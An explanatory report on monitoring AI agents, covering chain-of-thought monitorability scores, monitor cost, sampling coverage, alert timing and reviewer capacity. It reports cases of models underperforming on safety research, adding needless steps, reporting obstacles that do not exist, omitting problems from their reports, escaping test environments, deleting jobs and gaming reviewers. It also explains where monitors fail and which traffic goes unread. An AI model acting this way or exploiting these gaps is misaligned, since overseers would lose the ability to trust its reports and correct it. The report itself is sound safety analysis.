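- In an outcome-property test, researchers can check some property of the result independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which uses it to follow models through training, defines it as recall multiplied by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

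g-mean² = *r*(1 − *f*).

A perfect monitor scores 1, a coin flip scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81. A monitor with 81.8% recall and a 1% false-positive rate gets the same score but would raise only a tenth as many false alarms. The score is useful for comparing models and monitors, but a company looking for rare harm also needs to know each rate.

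Intervention tests require an estimate of how many answers a hint influenced, because nobody can tell which individual answers it influenced. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The rate rises from 20% to 80%, so the hint probably accounts for about 75% (60/80) of the hinted answers the model gives when it sees the hint. OpenAI's score for these tests takes that share into account.

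With so few attempts, the rate will appear to rise by chance on roughly half of the questions even if a hint has no effect. The original method kept those questions, and so penalised monitors for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist. In a test of deliberate underperformance, this made monitorability appear to fall late in one of OpenAI's training runs, when the model had in fact largely stopped underperforming. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of every 30 attempts to decide whether the hint had a real effect and the other 12 to compute the score. With this correction, too few valid questions remained late in the run to compute a score.

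Other developers have begun to use the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies them with 30 attempts at each of a question's two versions, so every question takes 60 runs of the model, plus the monitor's readings. Measuring how well a monitor handles subtle failures can therefore itself take a lot of compute.

### More capable reviewers and longer reasoning

OpenAI had many monitors judge the same model, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning monitors did better when they reasoned for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that extra reasoning also helps a weak monitor watch a strong agent. This is useful because a developer may have more reason to trust an older, weaker model than the new one it monitors.

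In OpenAI's tests on a smaller model, o4-mini, extra reasoning by the monitor helped more when the monitor could see the chain of thought. The recall formula predicts this. Raising *k* from 50% to 75% adds 10 points of recall when 40% of harmful cases contain evidence, and 20 points when 80% do. A company that can get access to the chain of thought should therefore usually do so before paying for longer reasoning by the monitor.

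METR's January 2026 test measured how often monitors caught agents doing a small secret task alongside an official one. It paired six official tasks with nine secret ones and ranked the models by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more secret tasks, and agents with longer time horizons completed more of them unnoticed. When monitors couldn't see the agents' reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent succeeded unnoticed. If that pattern holds, a company has to keep upgrading its monitor as its agents improve just to maintain the monitor's recall.

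METR's stronger monitors had little room to improve on the more obvious secret tasks. GPT-5 caught nearly every successful run in which the agent installed and ran a vulnerability scanner. Most of the runs it missed were ones where the agent could work out a short answer in reasoning the monitor couldn't see, then write only a few words to a file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably catch some of these.

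Some other misses were failures of judgement. GPT-4o detected an agent running the security tool but judged that this might be part of the official task. The evidence was in the transcript, so a better reviewer can avoid this kind of mistake.

Another set of experiments from early 2026 measured how monitors' accuracy varies with their cost. The researchers told agents to secretly sabotage long office-assistant tasks (SHADE-Arena), machine-learning projects (MLE-Sabotage) and short programming problems (BigCodeBench-Sabotage). On the machine-learning projects, the best monitor available at each price improved quickly at first, then very little with further spending. Across all the monitors tested, accuracy rose roughly in line with cost, but that average includes monitors that were poor value. A company that always picks the best monitor for its money will reach diminishing returns much sooner.

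### More information can help or mislead

In METR's test, monitors caught an average of 52% of GPT-5's successful secret tasks without access to its reasoning and 80% with access. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 78%. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's, which may explain the smaller gain. Claude was also easier to catch without access to reasoning. METR originally published a much larger gain for GPT-5 and corrected it in July 2026.

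These figures are imprecise. With METR's 5% false-positive rate and 120 innocent runs, about six runs determine each threshold. For some pairs of agent and monitor, the share of runs the monitor missed was uncertain by a range of about 50 percentage points.

OpenAI also found that, in almost every setting, monitors given the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final answers. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low in a test of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

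But the sabotage experiments showed that giving a monitor more to read can make it less effective. The researchers compared monitors that saw only the agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. They also tried a two-step method in which a model first picks out suspicious excerpts, and the final judgment is based only on those excerpts and the description of the official task. In seven of eight combinations of monitor and setting, a monitor with less information beat the one that saw everything. Monitors that saw only actions were never the best, and were the worst in five of the eight combinations.

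This is probably because the agents' reasoning contained excuses as well as evidence. Agents often mentioned the secret task openly, and the monitor then concluded that the user must have asked for it, even though the monitor had the user's instructions. Setting a few excerpts beside those instructions made the mismatch easier to see.

In a more extreme case, METR reported that a monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in one incident when it saw the AI's reasoning and about 50% when it did not. The monitor wasn't necessarily better without the reasoning, because it might also flag many more harmless actions in ordinary sessions. For risky work, a company could run the monitor both ways and investigate any action that either run flags. This would use at most about twice as much compute, but it would also produce more false alarms.

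The two-step method did best on the short programming problems. The table shows how many percentage points it added to recall at a 1% false-positive rate over the best one-step alternative using GPT-4.1-mini.

| Model that picks excerpts | Model that judges them | Gain on all sabotage | Gain on subtle sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | 31.5 | 39 |

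The difference between the rows suggests that the larger GPT-4.1 adds about 19 points on subtle sabotage. The second row alone is not an entirely fair comparison, because the one-step monitors did not use the larger model.

The larger model costs little here because the smaller one does most of the reading. Suppose a transcript has 20,000 tokens, the smaller model reads it for $0.20, and the larger model costs five times as much per token. The larger model would cost $1 if it read everything. If it reads only 1,000 tokens of excerpts and instructions, it adds $0.05, bringing the total to $0.25. In the earlier example, where each point of recall was worth $0.10 a session, 19 points would be worth $1.90 a session.

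Like any cascade, this method can lose evidence at an early stage. On the office-assistant tasks, the model that picked the excerpts quite often classified the sabotage as harmless and left out the most incriminating passages, so the final judge never received them. The researchers don't yet recommend the method for real deployments. It also helped GPT-4.1-mini more than it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a strong modern reviewer might gain less from it. On the other hand, the test transcripts had at most about 40,000 tokens, and finding the right passage is likely to be harder in the much longer sessions that agents now run.

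### The monitorability tax

A company can also create more evidence by making the agent reason for longer. OpenAI found that models tend to be easier to monitor when they think for longer. It also found that a small model that reasons a lot can match a larger one that reasons little, while being easier to monitor. Larger models do more computation per token, so they may be able to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

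To test this, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of ability. Choosing a smaller model that reasons more usually meant using more compute, losing a little ability, or both. OpenAI calls this the monitorability tax.

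Suppose a large model uses 10 units of compute per thousand tokens and needs 2,000 tokens for a task, while a small model uses 2 units per thousand and needs 15,000. A reviewer uses 1 unit per thousand tokens it reads.

| | Large model, little reasoning | Small model, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 20 units | 30 units |
| Monitoring | 2 units | 15 units |
| Total | 22 units | 45 units |
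| Monitoring overhead | 10% | 50% |

Inference takes 10 extra units of compute, and the reviewer also has 13,000 more tokens to read. The usual overhead figure counts only the reviewer's extra reading. If the company monitored the small model with a probe that used almost no compute, the overhead figure would stay close to zero and leave out the 10 extra units of inference.

OpenAI's result warrants caution. The company trained each model only once, and the middle-sized one didn't fit the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also did not count time, and a smaller model that writes more may take longer to finish.

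A monitor doesn't always catch more when the model it watches writes more reasoning. In the sabotage experiments, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught 61.7% of subtle sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning mode off, when the text the model wrote between actions counted as its reasoning. With reasoning mode on, the monitor caught 20.0%, although the transcripts were about ten times as long. The extra text did contain useful evidence, but only some monitoring methods could find it. In all four comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models, the best method for the reasoning model did better than the best method for the non-reasoning model.

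OpenAI also tried asking the model questions after it had finished, such as whether it had used a hint. The model still has its earlier reasoning when it answers, and may write down something it left out before. This improved monitorability, especially for models that had reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further. Most of the benefit depended on showing the monitor the model's new reasoning as well as its reply, because the reasoning revealed more than the reply did.

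The results are preliminary, but follow-up questions have a financial advantage. A company pays the monitorability tax on every session, but it can ask follow-up questions only in sessions that already look suspicious.

### Less evidence in newer models

In December 2025, OpenAI reported that two of its largest reinforcement-learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability, but warned that larger runs might. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published nine months later, describes a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models.

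The monitor in the main comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol, set to reason at a high level, so too little monitoring compute is an unlikely explanation. Astra tended to write less reasoning and to leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needed. On several tests, the gap with Sol mostly disappeared when Astra wrote as much as Sol did, so spending more compute on Astra's reasoning might recover some of the loss. The gap remained on two tests. In one of these, information in the question had shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason that seemed independent of that information.

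Monitors that saw everything did worse on Astra than on Sol for most output lengths, while those that saw only actions did better on Astra. Part of that improvement was real, because Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. But in one test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. According to OpenAI, Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol had the same success rate on problems that take a person under 4 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the increase is real, a reviewer could read everything the model writes and still miss a step that would take a person half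 an hour.

In OpenAI's tests of deliberate misbehaviour, detection depended heavily on the type of failure. When researchers told Astra to break into a decoy system, a monitor with the full transcript caught every successful attack. When they told Astra or Sol to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, an early layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of it. A deliberately wrong answer to one question looks much like an honest mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

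OpenAI points out that most of the worrying results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it expects evasion to be largely limited to tasks Astra can do without written reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even where the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. A model can write down the steps it needs without mentioning a factor that influenced the result.

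The decline continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to thezvi, OpenAI reports that the model is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The model is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. A reviewer could detect such an omission by comparing the report with the logs, but not by reading the report alone.

### Poor work on safety research

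The clearest example of a subtle failure in real use comes from OpenAI, whose researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary steps to safety projects, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by thezvi, in most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

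OpenAI then tested Astra on matched coding tasks that it presented either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme for the safety versions and about 16% for the capabilities versions. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Most of Astra's gap remained when OpenAI excluded runs in which the model refused or explicitly decided to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt in the chain of thought.

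A monitor could look for those doubts, but it would raise many false alarms. In employees' everyday use, 7.9% of Astra's chains of thought on safety tasks contained one, compared with 2.9% on capabilities tasks. Astra explicitly decided to withhold help without telling the user in only 0.25% of safety and alignment requests. Even if all of those cases included a doubt, only about 1 flag in 32 would point to such a decision. Some of the other flags might point to poor work that the model never explained, but the monitor couldn't distinguish those flags from false alarms.

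Nobody has shown that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats some of these tasks as questionable but avoids refusing openly. Much safety research involves attacking models or training them to misbehave, which resembles work that models learn to refuse. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. If Williams is right, a reviewer looking for a secret plan may find nothing, however long it reasons.

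Tests before release had not settled whether Astra would undermine safety work. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research in an evaluation that didn't prompt it to do so. But the news site Transformer reports that Williams was already saying at the launch that he was very worried about the model underperforming on safety tasks it disliked.

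OpenAI measured the problem by comparing groups of sessions, which can reveal a pattern that no single transcript contains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16% at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about 490 independent items under each description. If each session cost $5 and had ten independent items, the test would take 98 sessions and cost $490. A real test would need more sessions, because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

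### When the reviewer needs different evidence

More compute for the reviewer helps when the transcript contains evidence that the reviewer overlooks, misunderstands or excuses, but not when an honest agent could have produced the same transcript. A company can find out which problem it has by telling its best reviewer what went wrong in known failures and asking it to point to the evidence. The company should make the same accusation about some harmless transcripts, because a reviewer that expects to find something may invent it. If the reviewer can tell the real failures from the false accusations, a better or longer reading could catch more failures. If it can't, the company should spend its money on collecting other evidence.

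The right evidence depends on the failure. It could be a comparison of matched tasks for a possible bias against some kind of work, or a network log for a hidden network connection. OpenAI is investigating activation probes as an alternative to chain-of-thought monitoring, but people can't easily label training examples of a failure they don't recognise.

Rerunning both spam filters on all 1,000 emails would show that the old one is better, and would probably take less compute than having a larger model read the transcript a second time.

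## How much activity to check, and how quickly

A monitor can catch a failure only in activity it examines, and it can prevent harm only if someone or something stops the agent in time. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that every session is checked by at least a monitor that uses little compute. In practice, AI companies leave some of their agents' work unread, read only samples of other work, and often discover problems long after they happen.

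### What a random sample can find

Suppose a company reads a random share *s* of its agents' sessions, and *k* of all the sessions are harmful. Each harmful session has a 1 − *s* chance of staying out of the sample. If the company draws each session independently, the chance that all *k* stay out is (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

| Share of sessions read | Chance of including at least one of ten harmful sessions | Harmful sessions needed for an even chance | Harmful sessions needed for a 95% chance |
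|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 3,466 | 14,978 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 347 | 1,497 |
| 5% | 40% | 14 | 59 |
| 25% | 94% | 3 | 11 |

For small samples, the number needed for an even chance is roughly 0.7 divided by *s*, so halving the sample doubles it.

The reviewer also has to recognise the harm in a session it reads. If it reads a fraction *s* of sessions and has recall *r*, its chance of catching at least one of *k* harmful sessions is 1 − (1 − *sr*)ᵏ. With 50% recall, it takes 693 harmful sessions to have an even chance of catching at least one if the reviewer reads 0.2% of sessions, and 28 if it reads 5%.

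A company that reads a 5% sample of sessions will probably see one of 14 harmful ones, but the other 13 would go unread. Sampling is therefore most useful when the same fault keeps recurring and the company can fix it after one catch. On average, a 5% sample first includes a harmful session when the 20th one occurs, and a 0.2% sample when the 500th does. At ten harmful sessions a day, that takes about two days with the 5% sample and 50 days with the 0.2% sample.

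The formula overstates the chance of finding a harmful session if harmful sessions cluster and the company samples whole clusters. Suppose all ten harmful sessions belong to one project. A company that picks 5% of its projects and reads them in full has a 5% chance of finding any of the ten, compared with 40% if it draws 5% of the sessions in every project. Failures often cluster because one badly configured environment affects every run inside it. Anthropic searched 481 million old transcripts for cases where its models had reached the open internet, and all four incidents it found came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

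A larger sample doesn't have to use much compute. If a reviewer model uses 30% as much compute as the inference it reads, a 0.2% sample adds 0.06% of overhead and a 5% sample adds 1.5%. A company without enough compute to review 5% of everything can still review 5% of the work where an agent could do the most damage.

### The traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes two monitors that read transcripts of its employees' AI use after the fact. One reads only what the model writes, while the other also reads the prompts. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of how much each monitor covers.

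| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls by common coding agents that might have a large impact | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
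| All traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The monitor that reads prompts also examines everything the other monitor flags. A blog post on the security content of the document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that about half of the text from agent software reaches the prompt-reading monitor at some point.

According to the same post, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. The main ones occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet. The most serious case was an attempt to plant malicious code in an open-source project. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the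 other two. Even if all ten runs had been in Anthropic's traffic, a 0.2% sample of runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them.

The chance is lower still for some of the incidents that Anthropic itself found. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A 0.2% sample of runs has a 0.8% chance of including at least one of those four, and a 5% sample has about a 19% chance.

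These figures assume that Anthropic sampled whole runs. Anthropic gives the sampling rate as a share of traffic, which could also mean individual exchanges between the model and its software. If each of the four runs contained 100 incriminating exchanges, a 0.2% sample of exchanges would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. But the monitor would then see a single exchange out of context, and one step of an attack often looks like ordinary security work.

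Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's work on containing and monitoring agents had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

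Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely partly because, in thezvi's paraphrase, a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times to succeed once, so the company would catch it at least once. A few attempts may be enough if a monitor reads everything, but if it reads only 0.2% of activity, it takes about 1,500 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out from the milder misbehaviour that companies already detect and tolerate. According to Diario TI, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October and concluded that the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, rather than because of the safeguards.

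When *s* is zero, the formula gives a zero chance of detection, however many sessions are harmful. This was the case in July for the OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, because the company's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in them. Diario TI reports that OpenAI now monitors every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. A company may still monitor less than it intends to. METR and Redwood Research found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July.

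A single coverage figure for a whole company can hide such gaps. Suppose coding agents produce 90% of a company's traffic and evaluations the other 10%. If the company reads all of the coding traffic and 0.2% of the evaluations, its overall coverage is just over 90%, but it reads only one in 500 harmful evaluation runs. thezvi argues that every output, however harmless it seems, should have at least a small chance of being randomly reviewed. A 1% minimum would add about 0.3% overhead with the reviewer described above, and would give a 50% chance of seeing a fault by its 69th occurrence.

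### Keeping a record of what nobody checked

Activity that no monitor reads at the time can still be checked later if the company has kept a record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that, for vendors whose workers rate the models' answers, disabled the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting also stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged, but Anthropic had kept transcripts and later ran a classifier over them. Apart from deliberate security tests, it flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no worrying misuse in them.

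In the other incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because they noticed the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm that.

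Some harm is also visible only across many requests. Anthropic says that attackers have used stolen accounts or keys against the customers who own them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by comparing requests over time. The company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who chose Anthropic because it would keep nothing will not welcome this. OpenAI still honours its promises to customers who want no data kept when it monitors outside use of its models, and Diario TI notes that this can limit the context its monitors have.

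### Checking before or after the action

A blocking check delays every action it examines, including the harmless ones. If an agent takes 250 actions in a session and each check takes two seconds, the checks add about eight minutes. If an hour of delay costs the company $30 because a person or another system is waiting for the result, the checks cost about $4.20 a session in delay.

An asynchronous check adds no delay, but the harm continues until somebody responds to the alert. Let *D* be the loss that happens between the harmful action and that response, and let *w* be the cost of the delay per session. If both kinds of check have the same base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm costs, blocking is worth the delay when

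*brD* > *w*.

Suppose again that one session in 100,000 is harmful, recall is 50% and the full loss is $1 million. If the response to an asynchronous alert usually comes soon enough to prevent 80% of the loss, *D* is $200,000. Blocking is then worth an extra $1 a session, which is less than the delay costs. If the whole loss happens at once, *D* is $1 million and blocking is worth an extra $5 a session, slightly more than the delay costs.

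The company can do better by blocking selectively. If only ten of the 250 actions could do immediate and permanent damage, checking those ten in advance takes 20 seconds and costs about $0.17. A monitor can read the rest of the session later.

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a plan of this kind at Google DeepMind. For reversible, low-risk actions, the company can read transcripts after a delay and repair any damage. For particularly dangerous actions, such as major cyberattacks, it would block the action before it happens. The plan sets three levels of prevention and response according to how much harm a model could do, and four levels of detection according to how well it could hide.

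Waiting can also make a monitor more accurate. A blocking check has to decide within seconds, using only what the agent has done so far, while a later review can take several minutes and read the whole session. Suppose blocking would catch 40% of harmful sessions and a later review would catch 60%. The later review prevents more harm if people can act in time on more than two-thirds of the sessions it catches. That seems realistic for an agent that slowly corrupts a research project over a week, but not for one that sends money to a stranger.

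Blocking has another disadvantage during training. If a monitor stops an action, the model may fail the task and earn less reward, which could teach it to act in ways that the monitor doesn't notice. OpenAI monitors training runs asynchronously, which avoids this problem. Anthropic decided to use a real-time classifier in its riskier training environments, but modified it to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

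In evaluations, Anthropic now uses a classifier that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This approach suits evaluations because a false alarm usually wastes only one test run, while a real escape can damage somebody else's systems.

Even when harm is fully reversible, detecting it late means more work is lost in undoing it. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, apparently to earn more reward. The company went back to a saved version of the model and lost three days of training, but it would have lost a month if it had taken a month to notice.

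### How long detection takes in practice

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitoring system that reviewed its internal coding agents' work within 30 minutes. That is quick enough to stop an agent that is gradually going wrong, but too slow to stop one from deleting a database, which can take only a few seconds.

By October, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring and tested it on the agents' recorded activity from the July incident. In the test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their isolated environment. In the real incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that escape.

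The replay suggests that OpenAI's monitors could have prevented the breach if they had been running. But the replay is the company's own reconstruction, and Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI also expanded the system because of this incident, which makes it an easier test than an incident its engineers had never seen. A replay can measure when an alert would go out, but not how quickly staff would have understood it or what the agents would have done if staff had begun to intervene.

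A real incident in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model in an environment that was supposed to be sealed reached the outside world through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their isolation.

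Some of Anthropic's incidents took far longer to find. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to a report by The Hacker News that Diario TI cites. Anthropic's models also reached real systems during evaluations. The earliest of these incidents date from April, and Anthropic began the review that uncovered them on 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

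In that case, detection took months and the first response took less than a day. A security failure in April followed the same pattern. Contractors obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Once the company knew, it cut off access within 90 minutes. Halving the response time would barely have shortened either incident, so the company had much more to gain from wider coverage or more frequent checks.

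### Coverage, recall and response time together

Shah and Flynn say that Google DeepMind measures its monitoring by coverage, recall and time to response. If the three are independent of each other, then

share of harm prevented = coverage × recall × share of catches that come in time.

Suppose a company monitors 90% of its traffic, its monitor catches 80% of the harm in that traffic (its recall), and people act in time on a quarter of the catches. The company then prevents 18% of the harm. Raising either recall to 90% or coverage to 100% would increase this to about 20%, while acting in time on half of the catches would increase it to 36%. A company that tracks only recall could spend a lot on a better monitor and prevent little additional harm.

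The three can also affect each other. Widening coverage adds alerts, which may slow the people who respond to them. A quicker check usually gives the monitor less time to reason, so it may miss more. A company should therefore remeasure all three after changing any one.

Shah and Flynn give no figures for the three measures. Google DeepMind's prototype monitor, which checked about a million coding-agent tasks after the fact, sorts suspicious cases by type of threat, using a list based on human hackers' tactics, and passes them to people. What the team learned helped it build a live monitor for Google's Gemini Spark agent. This monitor can respond in real time to problems such as accidental data deletion. Delayed checking can therefore help developers design quicker checks, because it shows which problems are common enough to be worth intercepting. A million tasks is also enough to find fairly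 rare behaviour. If an agent does something once in 100,000 tasks and the monitor detects it half the time, we would expect about five examples in a million tasks.

### When people can't keep up

Even a quick alert doesn't help until someone is available to read it. Diario TI reports that only alerts from OpenAI's most advanced training runs can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people during working hours, and the company has switched off alerts for internal Codex traffic. The July incident began in evaluations, which seem to be covered only during working hours. If so, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could go unread for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. That is about twice the 30-hour head start in OpenAI's replay.

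False alarms are the reason for these limits. Suppose 100,000 sessions run during the 128 hours each week that fall outside working hours. A monitor with a 0.1% false-positive rate would wake the engineer on duty 100 times, or about once every 77 minutes. To limit false alarms to one a week, the rate would have to be 0.001%. A company could reserve night-time alerts for the few cases that an expensive reviewer considers urgent, but it would then find out about the others in the morning.

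OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the delay even when everyone is asleep, but a false alarm at night could stop a training run. OpenAI doesn't routinely send cases from customers' use of its models to its own staff. The system can pause the conversation, and business customers can receive the alerts themselves.

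During working hours, the number of cases people can read becomes the limit. According to thezvi, Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week by hand. Suppose a company can also read 50 a week, and its agents run a million sessions a week, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones, and people choose at random which flagged sessions to read.

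| Arrangement | True flags a week | False flags a week | Flags people read | Harmful sessions people find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor reads 5% of sessions | 0.45 | 50 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Monitor reads every session | 9 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Every session, with twice the staff | 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.89 |
| Every session, with a second filter | 4.5 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Reading every session takes 20 times as much monitoring compute as reading 5% of them, but the same staff find no more harmful sessions. Wider coverage increases true and false flags in the same proportion, so each flag a reviewer opens is as likely as before to be a false alarm. Doubling the staff doubles the number of harmful sessions found, but finding all nine harmful sessions would take about 20 times the original staff.

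The filter in the last row removes all but one in 185 false flags and loses half of the true ones. People can then read everything that remains and find ten times as much harm as before. Because the filter examines only about 1,000 sessions, it would add only about 10% to the monitoring compute even if it used 100 times as much compute per session as the first monitor.

According to thezvi, Anthropic reports a factor of roughly 185 for its own second stage, but in two cases that stage also discarded most of the true positives. thezvi considers this acceptable if the losses are random, since repeated misbehaviour would still reach a person eventually, but a real problem if the losses follow a pattern.

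The table's assumption that people choose flags at random understates the value of wider coverage. If the monitor ranks its flags well, people can review the top 50 instead, and that top 50 is better when the monitor reads every session. With a perfect ranking, they would find all nine harmful sessions that the monitor flags. The value of wider coverage therefore depends on how well the monitor can tell real problems from false alarms among the sessions it flags, which is harder than separating suspicious sessions from ordinary ones.

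Delays also build up well before reviewers reach their limit. Suppose one reviewer clears an average of ten flags an hour, flags arrive at random times, and some take much longer to clear than others. In the standard mathematical model of such a queue, the average time from a flag to a verdict is

1 / (10 − flags per hour) hours.

The average time to a verdict is 12 minutes with five flags an hour, one hour with nine, and ten hours with 9.9. A company that wants verdicts within minutes has to employ reviewers who have nothing to review for much of the day, and a manager looking for savings may see them as surplus.

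Anthropic ran into both limits when it checked its training environments for flaws that reward cheating. By spring 2026, automated checks were flagging problems faster than people could judge and fix them. The company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those environments before the freeze ended. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing flags, which should prevent some mistakes but will probably make each review take longer. Human review of its agents' transcripts is slow too, and METR found in October that it ran days behind.

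### Testing the whole process

A company can test its monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to resemble harmful behaviour by an agent. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about such tests. It concluded that outsiders could not judge how well either company's monitoring worked overall.

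Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reached a person after the later filters. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, if a tenth of harmful cases are subtle and employees never report them, a monitor could miss them all and still flag every transcript that employees flagged.

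GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble the real attacks that a company fears, since the second and third figures mean little otherwise.

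Suppose a company monitors 80% of the relevant traffic, its monitor flags 90% of the synthetic attacks in that traffic, half of the flagged attacks get through the filters, and reviewers escalate 80% of those. The whole process catches about 29% of attacks. If the company published only the 90%, outsiders could easily think its monitoring was three times as effective as it is. With the full set of figures, the company could also see where to spend next. A perfect monitor would raise the total from 29% to 32%, while a filter that kept 90% of the true flags would raise it to 52%, provided the reviewers could handle the extra cases.

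## When idle compute should go to oversight

Testing a monitor with synthetic attacks takes compute, but the results aren't urgent, so a company can run the tests overnight. Much other oversight work can also wait, which makes it a natural use for idle compute. However, other people want that capacity too, and much of it becomes available at the wrong time of day for urgent checks.

### Where idle capacity comes from

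People send fewer requests at night, so the chips a company bought to handle afternoon demand are used less. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) estimated the hourly power use of 155,410 graphics processors at the Chinese technology company Alibaba over 185 days. On average, power use was lowest at around 6 a.m. and highest at around 5 p.m., but the gap between the highest and lowest hours of a day was only about 6% of average power use.

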